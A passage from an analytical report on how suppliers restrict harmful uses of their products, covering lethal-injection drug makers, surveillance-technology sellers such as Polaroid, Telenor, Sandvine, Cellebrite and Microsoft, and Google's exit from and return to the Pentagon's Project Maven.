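Compounding pharmacies were harder to block because they could make pentobarbital locally without buying it from a restricted maker, but they were vulnerable to publicity. The Associated Press' *Execution drug cost quadruples for Texas prisons* reports that the price rose from $350 a dose to $1,500 a vial when Texas's supplier quit after a public backlash. Missouri paid as much as $8,000 a dose. Compounded drugs also expire sooner, and Michigan Public's *Unmarked cars and secret orders* (2024) reports that Texas retested old vials and gave them new use-by dates.

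States responded to the publicity by passing secrecy laws. They argued that suppliers feared retaliation if opponents of the death penalty learned their names, according to Death Penalty News' *US death penalty and execution drugs* (2016). Texas passed its law in 2015, and Florida exempted its suppliers from disclosure in 2022. Indiana's law goes further by keeping the supplier's identity out of civil and criminal proceedings and exempting the supplier from oversight by the pharmacy and medical licensing boards.

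South Carolina's experience suggests that secrecy laws help states get execution drugs. The state carried out no executions between May 2011 and September 2024, and its officials blamed the lack of drugs. It passed a secrecy law in 2023, obtained pentobarbital within months and resumed executions the next year.

States that could not get barbiturates tried other drugs or other methods. Florida began using midazolam in 2013, and Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona followed. Florida later switched to a combination that no other state uses, which begins with the anaesthetic etomidate. Tennessee carried out five of its seven executions between 2017 and 2025 by electrocution, though it spent nearly $600,000 on drugs in those years, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Records Show Tennessee Officials Have Spent Nearly $600,000 of Taxpayer Funds*. Alabama introduced nitrogen gas in January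 2024, and by May 2026 Alabama and Louisiana had executed eight people with it. South Carolina executed three prisoners by firing squad in 2025. Indiana's House narrowly rejected a firing squad bill in 2026.

Where states kept buying pentobarbital, the price rose far beyond anything seen in 2011. Indiana bought 12 vials for $900,000 in February 2024 ($75,000 each) and six more for $275,000 in April 2025 (about $46,000 each), then spent a further $100,000 for an execution that October, according to an inventory log described in Indiana Public Media's *New records show additional Indiana dollars paid for last round of execution drugs* (2026). A pharmacist told NBC News that a 2.5-gram vial of the commercial product costs about $2,500. At least $600,000 of Indiana's spending went on doses that expired. Texas spent more than $775,000 in about a year, and Idaho spent $200,000 on drugs it never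 used, according to Bedard (2025), *New Documents Reveal Texas Has Spent More Than $775,000*.

These prices make executions more expensive. In 2025 Governor Mike Braun of Indiana said he would not keep restocking at $300,000 a dose (Death Penalty Information Center, *Governor Says Indiana Will Not Purchase More Lethal Injection Drugs*). But the state bought more for an execution that October, and it executed Jeffrey Weisheit in the autumn of 2026 despite lawmakers' concerns about its drug supplier.

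Indiana also told a court that its pentobarbital came from a manufacturer, not a compounding pharmacy. If so, somebody probably broke a distribution agreement, unless the manufacturer had none.

### How many executions did the limits prevent?

The annual counts come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026). The 2026 figure runs to November 19. It is the five-year total in *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026) minus the Center's counts for the earlier years.

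| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 37 | 2015 | 28 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2009 | 52 | 2016 | 20 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2017 | 23 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2019 | 22 | 2026 | 39 (to Nov. 19) |
| 2013 | 39 | 2020 | 17 | | |
| 2014 | 35 | 2021 | 11 | | |

Executions had been falling since 1999, when there were 98, so the drop from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 should not be credited to the drug companies alone. Support for the death penalty was also weakening for reasons unrelated to drugs. Juries imposed 316 death sentences in 1996 and 23 in 2025. Fewer sentences do not reduce executions straight away, since prisoners executed in 2025 had spent an average of 27 years on death row and about 2,000 prisoners were still there. But the decline in sentences suggests that prosecutors, juries and governors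 had less appetite for executions, which would have reduced the number even if thiopental had been plentiful.

Between 1999 and 2009, executions fell by about 6 percent a year. If that decline had continued, there would have been about 216 executions from 2010 through 2014, compared with the actual 206, and about 157 from 2015 through 2019, compared with the actual 118. This rough estimate suggests that the drug shortage made almost no difference at first, when states had stocks and willing pharmacies, and could account for up to about 40 fewer executions in the next five years.

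The estimate is fragile. Starting from the peak year makes the earlier decline look steeper, so the later shortfall looks smaller. But some of the shortfall had nothing to do with supply. Florida stopped executions for more than a year and a half after the US Supreme Court struck down its sentencing law in 2016. The pandemic also makes the 2020 and 2021 figures hard to use.

Individual states provide better evidence than the national total. Ohio and South Carolina both stopped executions for years, and officials in both blamed problems getting drugs. Nevada called off an execution because a drug maker sued. Texas and Missouri kept executing prisoners with compounded pentobarbital. Supply limits seem to have had the most effect where officials were already hesitant or state law exposed suppliers, and much less where the governor and legislature were determined to continue.

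Drug makers limited executions almost entirely by restricting sales. Hospira's exit from the thiopental market, and the shortage before it, delayed some executions in 2010 and 2011, but states switched to pentobarbital within months and the annual number of executions barely changed. The exit did help by pushing states to a drug whose maker, Lundbeck, was willing to restrict its sale. Lundbeck's restrictions would have achieved little if states could still have bought thiopental freely. Restrictions became a serious obstacle only when many companies adopted them, so that states were also refused each substitute they tried.

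Drug supply does not explain the jump from 25 executions in 2024 to 47 in 2025 either. Florida carried out 19 of the 47, when its previous modern record for a year was eight, and it carried out another 20 in 2026 by November 19. The other states carried out 28 in 2025 and about 19 in 2026 by the same date. Florida's governor alone signs death warrants, and Ron DeSantis chose to sign many more. Robin Maher, director of the Death Penalty Information Center, also blames pressure from the Trump administration in Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026). Florida's unusual drug combination and its secrecy law made the surge possible, but the state had both before the surge began.

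The federal government now also opposes the drug makers' restrictions. The companies had gained export controls in Europe in 2011, but on his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to help states secure enough lethal-injection drugs.

### Did the restrictions make executions worse?

The main objection to the companies' limits is that they harmed the prisoners they were meant to protect. States replaced an anaesthetic long used in surgery with midazolam, which doctors do not normally use alone to keep a patient unconscious through severe pain. In 2014, Ohio's first execution with midazolam left a prisoner gasping, Oklahoma's execution of Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes, and Arizona's execution of Joseph Wood took nearly two hours. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the Supreme Court majority that allowed midazolam in 2015, noted that opponents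 of the death penalty had pressed companies to withhold better drugs. On this view, campaigners created the shortage and then cited the resulting executions as proof that lethal injection is cruel.

The drugs' limited shelf life could also cause harm. Arkansas scheduled eight executions in eleven days in 2017 because its midazolam was about to expire, which left lawyers and courts very little time for each case. In Indiana, witnesses reported a violent physical reaction when the state executed Benjamin Ritchie in May 2025, and defence lawyers questioned the age and storage of the drug. Officials denied that anything had gone wrong.

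Campaigners reply that the states are responsible for what they choose to inject. Matt Wells, deputy director of Reprieve US, says that states are buying drugs on a black market because they cannot obtain them legitimately, and that the system is "broken beyond repair". Lethal injections also seem to have gone wrong often before the restrictions. The political scientist Austin Sarat judged that about 7 percent of those up to 2010 did, a higher rate than for the methods they replaced. In June 2011, before Lundbeck acted, observers noted unusual movements during two executions that used its factory-made pentobarbital.

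Some of the worst recent cases involved problems with needles more than with drugs. Tennessee gave Christa Pike two doses of pentobarbital in September 2026 and she survived; her lawyers say the drug probably pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream. In November, Texas officials struggled to find a vein in Reinaldo Dennes, whose spiritual adviser said he begged them to kill him. A better supply of drugs would probably not have helped in either case. The objection is therefore convincing about midazolam and the rush to use drugs before they expire, but not about failed executions in general.

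Campaigners also expect such failures to turn the public against executions. Reprieve's Maya Foa told Newsweek that support had "dropped off a cliff" after the attempt to execute Pike. Gallup measured a smaller fall, from 52 to 49 percent in a year, though 49 percent is the lowest level since 1971.

The companies' limits created problems for some lawful users. *Navigating the new era of assisted suicide and execution drugs* (Riley, 2017) describes economic and regulatory hurdles for patients who want the same drugs for legal assisted dying. Epilepsy patients fared better because Lundbeck had designed its programme to keep hospitals supplied.

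The objection is strongest on secrecy. States passed secrecy laws largely because exposure was driving suppliers away, and they have since hidden more than the names of pharmacies. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes officials making false statements and barring media witnesses from executions. Campaigners can fairly answer that states chose concealment when they could have responded to a refusal by stopping executions. But the concealment has weakened the restrictions. A maker can enforce its contract against a distributor that resells to a prison only if it can identify the distributor, and in Indiana a maker could not get the name even by going to court.

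## What happened when sellers of surveillance technology cut off some uses or left a country?

Refusing later orders gives a seller of surveillance technology less control than it gives a drug maker that supplies prisons, because a phone network or an internet filter can keep working for years after delivery. Five companies that restricted some uses of their products, or left a country, differed widely in what they could still see and stop. Polaroid shipped film to an independent distributor and lost track of it, while Microsoft ran the servers that held its customer's data.

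### Polaroid's distributor in South Africa

Under apartheid, South Africa's system of white minority rule, Black South Africans had to carry a passbook at all times. It contained their photograph and personal history, and the government used it to control where they lived and when they could move about. In October 1970, a dozen Black employees of Polaroid, the American instant-camera company, put up posters about the passbooks at work. They accused the company of letting its cameras and film be used in the passbook system and of paying Black workers in South Africa far less than white ones. Time's *Polaroid's Big Gamble on Small Cameras* called the charges "embarrassingly accurate".

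Polaroid first defended itself by pointing to its distributor. Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* quotes a company memorandum that found "absolutely no indication whatsoever" that the government used Polaroid's ID-2 identification system to carry out apartheid. The memorandum explained that Polaroid had sold every ID-2 system to Frank & Hirsch, an independent local firm, which resold them to industrial users for purposes such as staff badges. This was a poor reason for confidence, because Polaroid did not choose whom Frank & Hirsch sold to.

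The protesters, who called themselves the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, wanted the company to leave South Africa completely and give its profits there to African liberation movements. Two weeks after a rally of more than 200 people, Polaroid announced that it would stop all sales that might serve apartheid directly or indirectly, as the Harvard Crimson reported in *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). Polaroid's founder, Edwin Land, then sent a group of employees to South Africa and promised to do whatever they decided. They agreed unanimously that Polaroid should stop selling to the government but continue its other business.

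Polaroid called the resulting policy an experiment. According to the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*, the company banned all sales to the South African government, including the police and military, and promised higher wages and more training at its distributors. Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* recounts Polaroid's argument that it could fight apartheid better from inside the country. Polaroid also fired the movement's two leaders. One of them, Caroline Hunter, urged a boycott of the company before the United Nations in 1971.

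In 1977 it came out that Frank & Hirsch had been selling Polaroid film to the South African government for passbooks, which Polaroid's managers denied knowing. On November 21, after a Boston Globe article by Robert Lenzner, Polaroid cut all business ties with South Africa. University of Wisconsin Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa* describes Polaroid as the first major American firm to leave the country for political reasons.

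It is unclear when the forbidden sales began, so Polaroid's ban may have worked for a time or hardly at all. Lundbeck later reviewed every order for a drug used in executions and made each buyer sign for it, but it was selling an emergency medicine to hospitals. Anyone could buy Polaroid film in a shop, so even an honest distributor could not have kept every roll from the state. But a national passbook system would need far more film than officials could buy in shops, and a company that checked its distributor's books would probably have noticed orders that large.

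Neither the ban nor the exit seems to have hindered the passbook system. The government required passbooks until 1986 and could have used ordinary photographs if instant film became scarce. The ban did not affect private customers, but the exit took the product away from them and ended any influence Polaroid had over wages at Frank & Hirsch.

The company had more effect on other firms. *The World Is Watching* (2015) credits the experiment with leading other American companies to question their presence in South Africa and with inspiring campaigns for universities to sell their shares in such companies. The study also traces the Sullivan Principles of 1977 to the experiment. In them, the minister Leon Sullivan urged American firms to treat their South African workers as they would treat workers at home. This influence came mostly from the promises about wages and the publicity. The Sullivan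 Principles dealt with the workplace and did not ask companies to stop selling to the state.

The UN Security Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa on November 4, 1977, and in February 1978 the US Commerce Department barred exports of American goods to the South African police and military. Polaroid probably deserves little credit for these measures, since the embargo followed the death in police custody of the activist Steve Biko and a crackdown on opposition groups. The US rule bound every American exporter, but unlike Polaroid's ban, it did not cover the whole South African government, so selling film to a civilian office that issued passbooks might still have been legal. The Reagan administration loosened the rule in 1982.

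### Telenor's sale in Myanmar

Telenor, a phone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had more than 18 million subscribers in Myanmar when the army seized power in February 2021. A mobile operator has records of who called whom and when, and its network is the obvious place to install eavesdropping equipment. In September 2021 Telenor said it had refused the junta's demand to install such equipment, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by SpaceWar.

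By then Telenor was already leaving Myanmar. In July it had agreed to sell its whole business there to M1 Group, a Lebanese company, for $105 million, or less than $6 a subscriber. Light Reading's *Telenor bids final farewell to Myanmar* explains that a key condition was that M1 have a local partner. The partner was Shwe Byain Phyu, a conglomerate with links to the military. A Reuters report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar junta backs Telenor unit sale* found that Shwe Byain Phyu's chairman was a director of a company in a consortium with a stake in Mytel, the military-owned phone operator. Industry sources told Reuters that the junta's leaders had accepted a joint proposal from M1 and Shwe Byain Phyu.

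Telenor completed the sale of its Myanmar business to M1 in March 2022. Shwe Byain Phyu was set to own 80 percent of the business, according to Myanmar Now's *Military-linked conglomerate set to own 80% of Telenor Myanmar*. M1 handed control to Shwe Byain Phyu on May 12. In *Military-linked company Shwe Byain Phyu has taken control of Telenor Myanmar* (2022), the activist group Justice For Myanmar traced the transfer through corporate records in Singapore.

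The customer data went to the buyer with the network. Telenor had said its licence required it to hand over all assets, including call records. Justice For Myanmar says the sale also included interception technology and so broke British, EU and Norwegian sanctions. This is hard to reconcile with Telenor's announcement that it had refused to install the army's equipment, unless Telenor already owned interception equipment and refused only to add more or to use it for the army. Either way, the refusal lasted only while Telenor owned the network.

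Telenor told its staff that it had to leave because Myanmar's laws conflicted with European laws and its own values, and that the sale was "the most realistic alternative to keep employees safe". The safety argument deserves weight because soldiers can arrest the staff of a company that defies an army. But dozens of employees asked Telenor's board chair to stop the sale, and complained that the company had told them too little about it. In 2021, 474 civil society groups in Myanmar had called the departure irresponsible, and in February 2022 someone filed a complaint in Norway over the risk to customers' data.

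Telenor had no obviously right choice. If it had stayed, it would probably have faced growing pressure to let the army listen in. Closing the network would have left millions of people without phone service during a conflict. A different buyer would still have needed the junta's approval. The best remaining option might have been to destroy the call records before selling, but this would have breached the licence and perhaps put staff in danger.

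Under Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company should weigh the harm that leaving may cause, and the danger of Telenor's sale was clear before it closed. The army did not need a substitute, since the same network kept running under an owner it had approved. Subscribers kept their phone service but lost an operator that had been willing to refuse the army's demands. Telenor expected a net cash outflow of about $173 million from leaving, more than the sale price. There is no sign that its departure won better terms for the other operators or changed any rule.

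### What Sandvine left running

Telenor sold its equipment along with the business. Sandvine, based in Waterloo, Canada, had already sold its equipment to the networks that used it. Its deep packet inspection systems examine internet traffic as it crosses a network so that the operator can sort, slow or block it. Internet providers use them to manage congestion, and governments can use them for censorship. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sandvine to withdraw from 56 countries following US sanctions*, researchers at the Citizen Lab, a digital rights group at the University of Toronto, had exposed cases in Turkey and Syria in which Sandvine equipment was allegedly used to redirect hundreds of people to spyware.

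In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, on the grounds that the Egyptian government had used the company's products to conduct mass monitoring of the web, block news, and target politicians and human rights activists. The listing would effectively ban Sandvine from obtaining American technology, according to Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Sandvine for Censorship, Web Monitoring in Egypt*. *Proceed with caution*, by the digital rights group Access Now, also names Belarus and Russia as Sandvine customers.

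Sandvine's investors led a change of ownership and board, and on October 21, 2024, eight months after blacklisting the company, the US government removed it from the list. By then Sandvine had left 32 countries that the Commerce Department called non-democratic and planned to leave 24 more, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Sandvine (2024) announced that it would sell its technology only in democratic countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security credited changes in how the company ran itself in its release, *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024).

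In other cases in this history, companies refused because of protesters or their own principles. The US government pushed Sandvine to refuse by threatening its access to American technology, which the company evidently valued more than its business in 56 countries. No boycott of Polaroid or Dow had a comparable effect.

Leaving a country does not remove the equipment a seller has already sold there. A week after the delisting, Ron Deibert, the Citizen Lab's director, said he could still see Sandvine installations in "a number of very problematic countries" and that they would probably be there for a while. The interview appears in the lab's *Empty Promises?* (2024). Without the seller's updates, such a system probably gets worse at recognising new apps and new tools for evading censorship, but one that only blocks a fixed list of news sites could work for years.

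Egypt, the country that had led to Sandvine's blacklisting, was among the last the company left. Sandvine, by then renamed AppLogic Networks, had until December 31, 2025 to withdraw fully, almost two years after the blacklisting. Early in 2026, the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) joined 10 rights organisations and several independent news platforms in a letter complaining to the company that it had not been open about the withdrawal, had offered no meaningful remedy to the people its technology had harmed, and had refused to talk seriously with Egyptian journalists and civil society groups despite an earlier promise.

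Sandvine did not answer when reporters asked for the full list of countries it was leaving. Without the list, outsiders cannot check whether the equipment in a given country still works, who maintains it or what has replaced it. The effect on censorship is therefore unknown, as is the harm to ordinary internet providers in the 56 countries, which lost a supplier regardless of how they had used its products.

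Sandvine's placement on the Entity List was, in principle, a warning to other sellers of filtering equipment. Access Now feared that the company's quick removal would weaken that warning by setting a precedent for letting companies off too early.

### Cellebrite's suspension in Serbia

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, makes tools that police use to unlock phones and copy what is on them. In December 2024 Amnesty International accused the Serbian police and intelligence agency of using these tools on the phones of a journalist and an activist and then planting spyware. About two months later, *Cellebrite suspends Serbia as a customer over alleged use of its technology* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reported that the company had cut Serbia off. However, in its statement of February 25, 2025, quoted in Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025), Cellebrite said only that it had stopped "the relevant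 customers" from using its products "at this time".

The company did not name those customers. It may have cut off every Serbian agency, or only the ones Amnesty had accused, in which case another agency could unlock phones for them. The words "at this time" also allow the company to reverse the cutoff later.

Even so, this refusal went further than Polaroid's. Cellebrite stopped the use of tools it had already sold, while Polaroid and Sandvine could only stop selling. The Slavko Ćuruvija Foundation's *Cellebrite suspends services to Serbia after confirming its technology was misused* (2025) attributes this to the company's access to its own technology in Serbia. The foundation, a Serbian press-freedom group, also says Cellebrite confirmed Amnesty's findings. Cellebrite had promised to investigate each claim, and it seems to have been able to do so without relying on the police to admit misuse.

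Three days after the suspension, Amnesty International published evidence that a Cellebrite exploit had been used to break into a Serbian student activist's phone. The exploit was a "zero-day", meaning it used a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about. A suspension cannot undo earlier break-ins. The authorities keep whatever they copied, and spyware already on a phone does not depend on Cellebrite.

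The Serbian police could probably replace the tools at some cost, because other companies sell phone-unlocking equipment. Detectives working on ordinary crimes presumably lost a useful tool along with those who had abused it. Amnesty did not think a company's suspension was enough. It called for a halt to all exports of surveillance and forensic technology to Serbia until the country had independent oversight, which would also have applied to Cellebrite's rivals.

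Serbia is probably a small part of Cellebrite's business, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if a large customer abused its tools.

### How Microsoft found out about Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, comparable to the US National Security Agency. In 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the two organisations then worked on a plan to move large amounts of intelligence material to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit came to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, and its officers could replay and analyse them. Sources in the unit described the ambition as "a million calls an hour" and put the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use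 of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* summarises these findings, which come from an investigation by the Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call.

Microsoft's standard terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians. The company first reviewed its business with the Israeli military after reporting by the Associated Press in early 2025. In May 2025, as Fortune noted, Microsoft publicly acknowledged for the first time that it had sold the Israeli military AI and cloud services during the war in Gaza. After interviewing dozens of employees, reading documents and hiring an outside firm to help, it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the defence ministry had broken its terms.

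Microsoft (2025) also said it could not see software that customers run on their own servers or the Israeli government's cloud, which other companies provide. Microsoft's promise not to read what customers store is a better explanation than these gaps for why the review missed the phone calls, because the calls were on Microsoft's own servers. The company can see how much storage customers use and where, but not what is in it.

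The Guardian published its findings on August 6, 2025. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The lawyers examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. As in the first review, nobody opened the ministry's files. Microsoft's own records were enough to support parts of the Guardian's account, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

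On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not reach because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft had promised the public that it would not support mass surveillance, and it had promised customers that it would not look at their data, so it needed a leak to enforce the first promise. It has good reason to keep the second, because few hospitals or governments would use a cloud whose owner read their files. The same conflict is harder to resolve when a military runs an AI model on a classified network.

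Privacy was probably not the only obstacle. In May 2026, *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, reported that Microsoft headquarters had sent investigators to its Israeli office to look into claims that local managers had not been fully open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, and several managers in its governance department left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over the office. Much of this account rests on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment.

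Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, gives some support to the idea that information had not been shared well inside the company. One of the five changes it announced concerns employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. The law may forbid these employees from telling headquarters about projects they know of. Other changes include stricter checks before the company signs national security contracts, regular reviews of how its policies apply as a customer's work changes, and a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously.

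### Where the recordings went

According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the article and about seven weeks before Microsoft's cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions.

Whether Microsoft helped with the move is in dispute. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the data protection regulator in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, to investigate. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the council cited allegations by Microsoft employees that the company had helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated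 mass processing* (2025) adds that the campaigners sent the regulator internal Microsoft files and that Microsoft disputed their criticism of its inquiries. Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) reports that the regulator was still assessing the complaint then. If the allegation is true, Microsoft helped the unit keep the archive, although it later said that storing it had broken its terms.

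Microsoft showed that it could turn off services to a military intelligence agency, but the cut-off did not reach the recordings. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, treated the case as evidence that a private company can now act as a "kill switch" on a state's surveillance. The case is better evidence that the unit was inconvenienced than that the surveillance stopped. Nobody outside the Israeli military seems to know how long the programme was interrupted, if it was.

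The refusal was also narrow. Microsoft kept selling the ministry software, translation and other cloud services, and said it would continue to protect Israel from cyberattacks. Campaigners called the disabled services a small subset provided to one unit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025). In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, rights groups complained that the company had not disclosed which services it had suspended and which it still provided. Microsoft's final report in June 2026 did not list them either. Protesters were still demanding a complete break in August 2026, a year after they set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

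In May 2026, Globes reported estimates that Israeli defence units had recently moved much of their cloud computing from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft to supply mostly simple products such as desktop software. The defence ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale.

Some of this move would have happened anyway. Israel awarded its government cloud contract to Amazon and Google in 2021, and its finance ministry had been pressing the defence ministry to leave Microsoft's office software. That contract's limits on cutting off agencies also predate the dispute, though Microsoft's refusal may have made them look wise to Israeli officials. Microsoft ended one use of its servers and lost part of the business that gave it influence over everything else.

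The restrictions may also have harmed legitimate users. The Yeshiva World's *Evidence at Risk* reported in October 2026 that they were complicating the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of October 7, 2023. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings that prosecutors wanted to use against him. A defendant has good reason to make such an argument, and it is unclear from the report whether the court would otherwise have accepted the recordings. But a limit on storing intercepted calls could cause this kind of harm, since the same archive can serve both mass surveillance and a criminal trial.

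### Hidden uses and equipment left behind

Use restrictions failed in South Africa, Serbia and Israel because the sellers did not know how their products were being used. A newspaper reporter discovered the prohibited use in South Africa, a human rights group in Serbia, and journalists with sources in an intelligence agency in Israel. Microsoft's own first review had found nothing wrong, although the company's full records were available. A contract term is therefore worth little unless the seller can inspect how the product is used or someone else is likely to expose violations.

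Even if customers and resellers hid the use, Microsoft and Polaroid could have asked more questions than they did. Microsoft's chief executive had met the unit's commander, and its staff had worked on moving the intelligence material, though they may not have known what it contained. Polaroid's employees had warned it about passbooks seven years before it left, and nothing suggests that it checked Frank & Hirsch's sales closely afterwards.

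Telenor and Sandvine fit the other pattern, in which a company leaves and its equipment keeps working. Polaroid fits it less well, because its cameras were not much use without film, which customers would eventually run out of after the company left. Cellebrite and Microsoft fit it least, because both could stop customers from using products they already had. The effect on the customer depends more on whether the product needs anything from the company after delivery than on whether the company leaves. An AI model on the supplier's own servers would be closer to Microsoft's Azure, while a copy on a military's own machines could be more like Sandvine's equipment.

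Some groups still object after a company leaves. Justice For Myanmar went on tracing the ownership of Telenor's old network, and press-freedom groups pursued Sandvine over Egypt. But a company's exit removes an objector with the power to refuse. Telenor had used that power in 2021, and Shwe Byain Phyu had little reason to.

These five cases all became scandals, and a limit that works produces no leaked documents, so the cases may make restrictions look worse than they are. Microsoft mentioned one possible example of a limit that worked, but only because it was defending itself. In the weeks after October 7, it gave the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages and turned down some of the requests. It did not say what it had refused, and no account has emerged of the government getting the refused help elsewhere.

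## What did Google gain by leaving Project Maven, and why did it return to military work?

In 2018 Google, like Polaroid, gave in to objections from its employees. It decided to give up its contract under Project Maven, the Pentagon's first big attempt to use AI in war, and promised not to build AI for weapons. By 2026 Google had dropped the promise and agreed to supply its Gemini models for secret military work. Maven had by then become the US military's main targeting system without Google's involvement.

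### What Google did for Maven

In 2017 American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of Maven, describes a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. In April 2017 the Pentagon approved Maven, which was to use software to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in the video and mark them on the analyst's screen.

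Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. It told employees that the work was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2019) reported on leaked messages in which executives hoped for $250 million a year and an opening to other defence business. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, described the work in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) as identifying objects in low-resolution drone footage, with the aim of saving lives.

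Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, insisted that it was not weapons work. But Manson told The Wire China that some of the project's founders had always had targeting in mind, although for several years even internal discussions avoided the word. The protesters were therefore closer to the truth about where the project was heading, even if the 2017 software only labelled objects.

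### The protest and the pledge

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition saying Google should not be in the business of war, and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. On June 1, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, as Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported. Google kept working on Maven until then, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

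A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

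Google stopped supplying AI for Maven, but its exit was less complete than the announcement suggested. In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud computing for some of it. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

### Did Google's departure delay Maven?

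Several companies took over Google's work, though news reports often attribute this to Palantir, a data-analysis company. A small startup, Xnor.ai, kept Google's algorithms running. Microsoft began image-recognition work for Maven in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, under contracts worth about $30 million and $20 million, according to DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* describes a further $142 million award to the staffing firm ECS Federal.

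Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Maven day to day, had hoped Google would make what Manson calls a "Google Earth for war", a digital map combining intelligence from many sources, but Google never delivered it. When Google declined to renew its contract, Cukor flew to Palantir and pitched the idea there. Palantir developed a pilot over about six months, Manson said in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The pilot became the Maven Smart System.

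Some people involved believe that Google's departure led to deaths. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who had approved Maven, said in June 2018 that Google's employees had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves because the software could save lives (MeriTalk). After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if the project had not been delayed, and he blamed Google's resistance. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports his claim and the best evidence against it. Google's algorithms were used in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards. A startup maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and stopped the work. By then Microsoft was already under contract.

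Maven had bigger problems than Google's departure. Special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version because it was useless to them, and even after it improved, more than half of its detections were wrong. Algorithms trained on desert footage fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines and could not recognise objects in snow in Ukraine. Another supplier would have faced the same difficulties, although Google's engineers might have solved some of them sooner.

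Google's departure probably delayed Maven by months at most. Cukor had to find someone else to build his map, which must have taken some effort. But the evidence is thin, because the programme's budget is classified, the Pentagon has exempted Maven from freedom-of-information requests for years, and officials have deleted contract records from public databases. Shanahan, who had reason to complain, seemed untroubled by November 2019. In FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven*, he said that he had been very pleased with Google's products, and that it was better to have had the dispute when they did than on the verge of a war.

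### How large Maven became

Maven had its first major test after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American officers used it to find possible Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in one day. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

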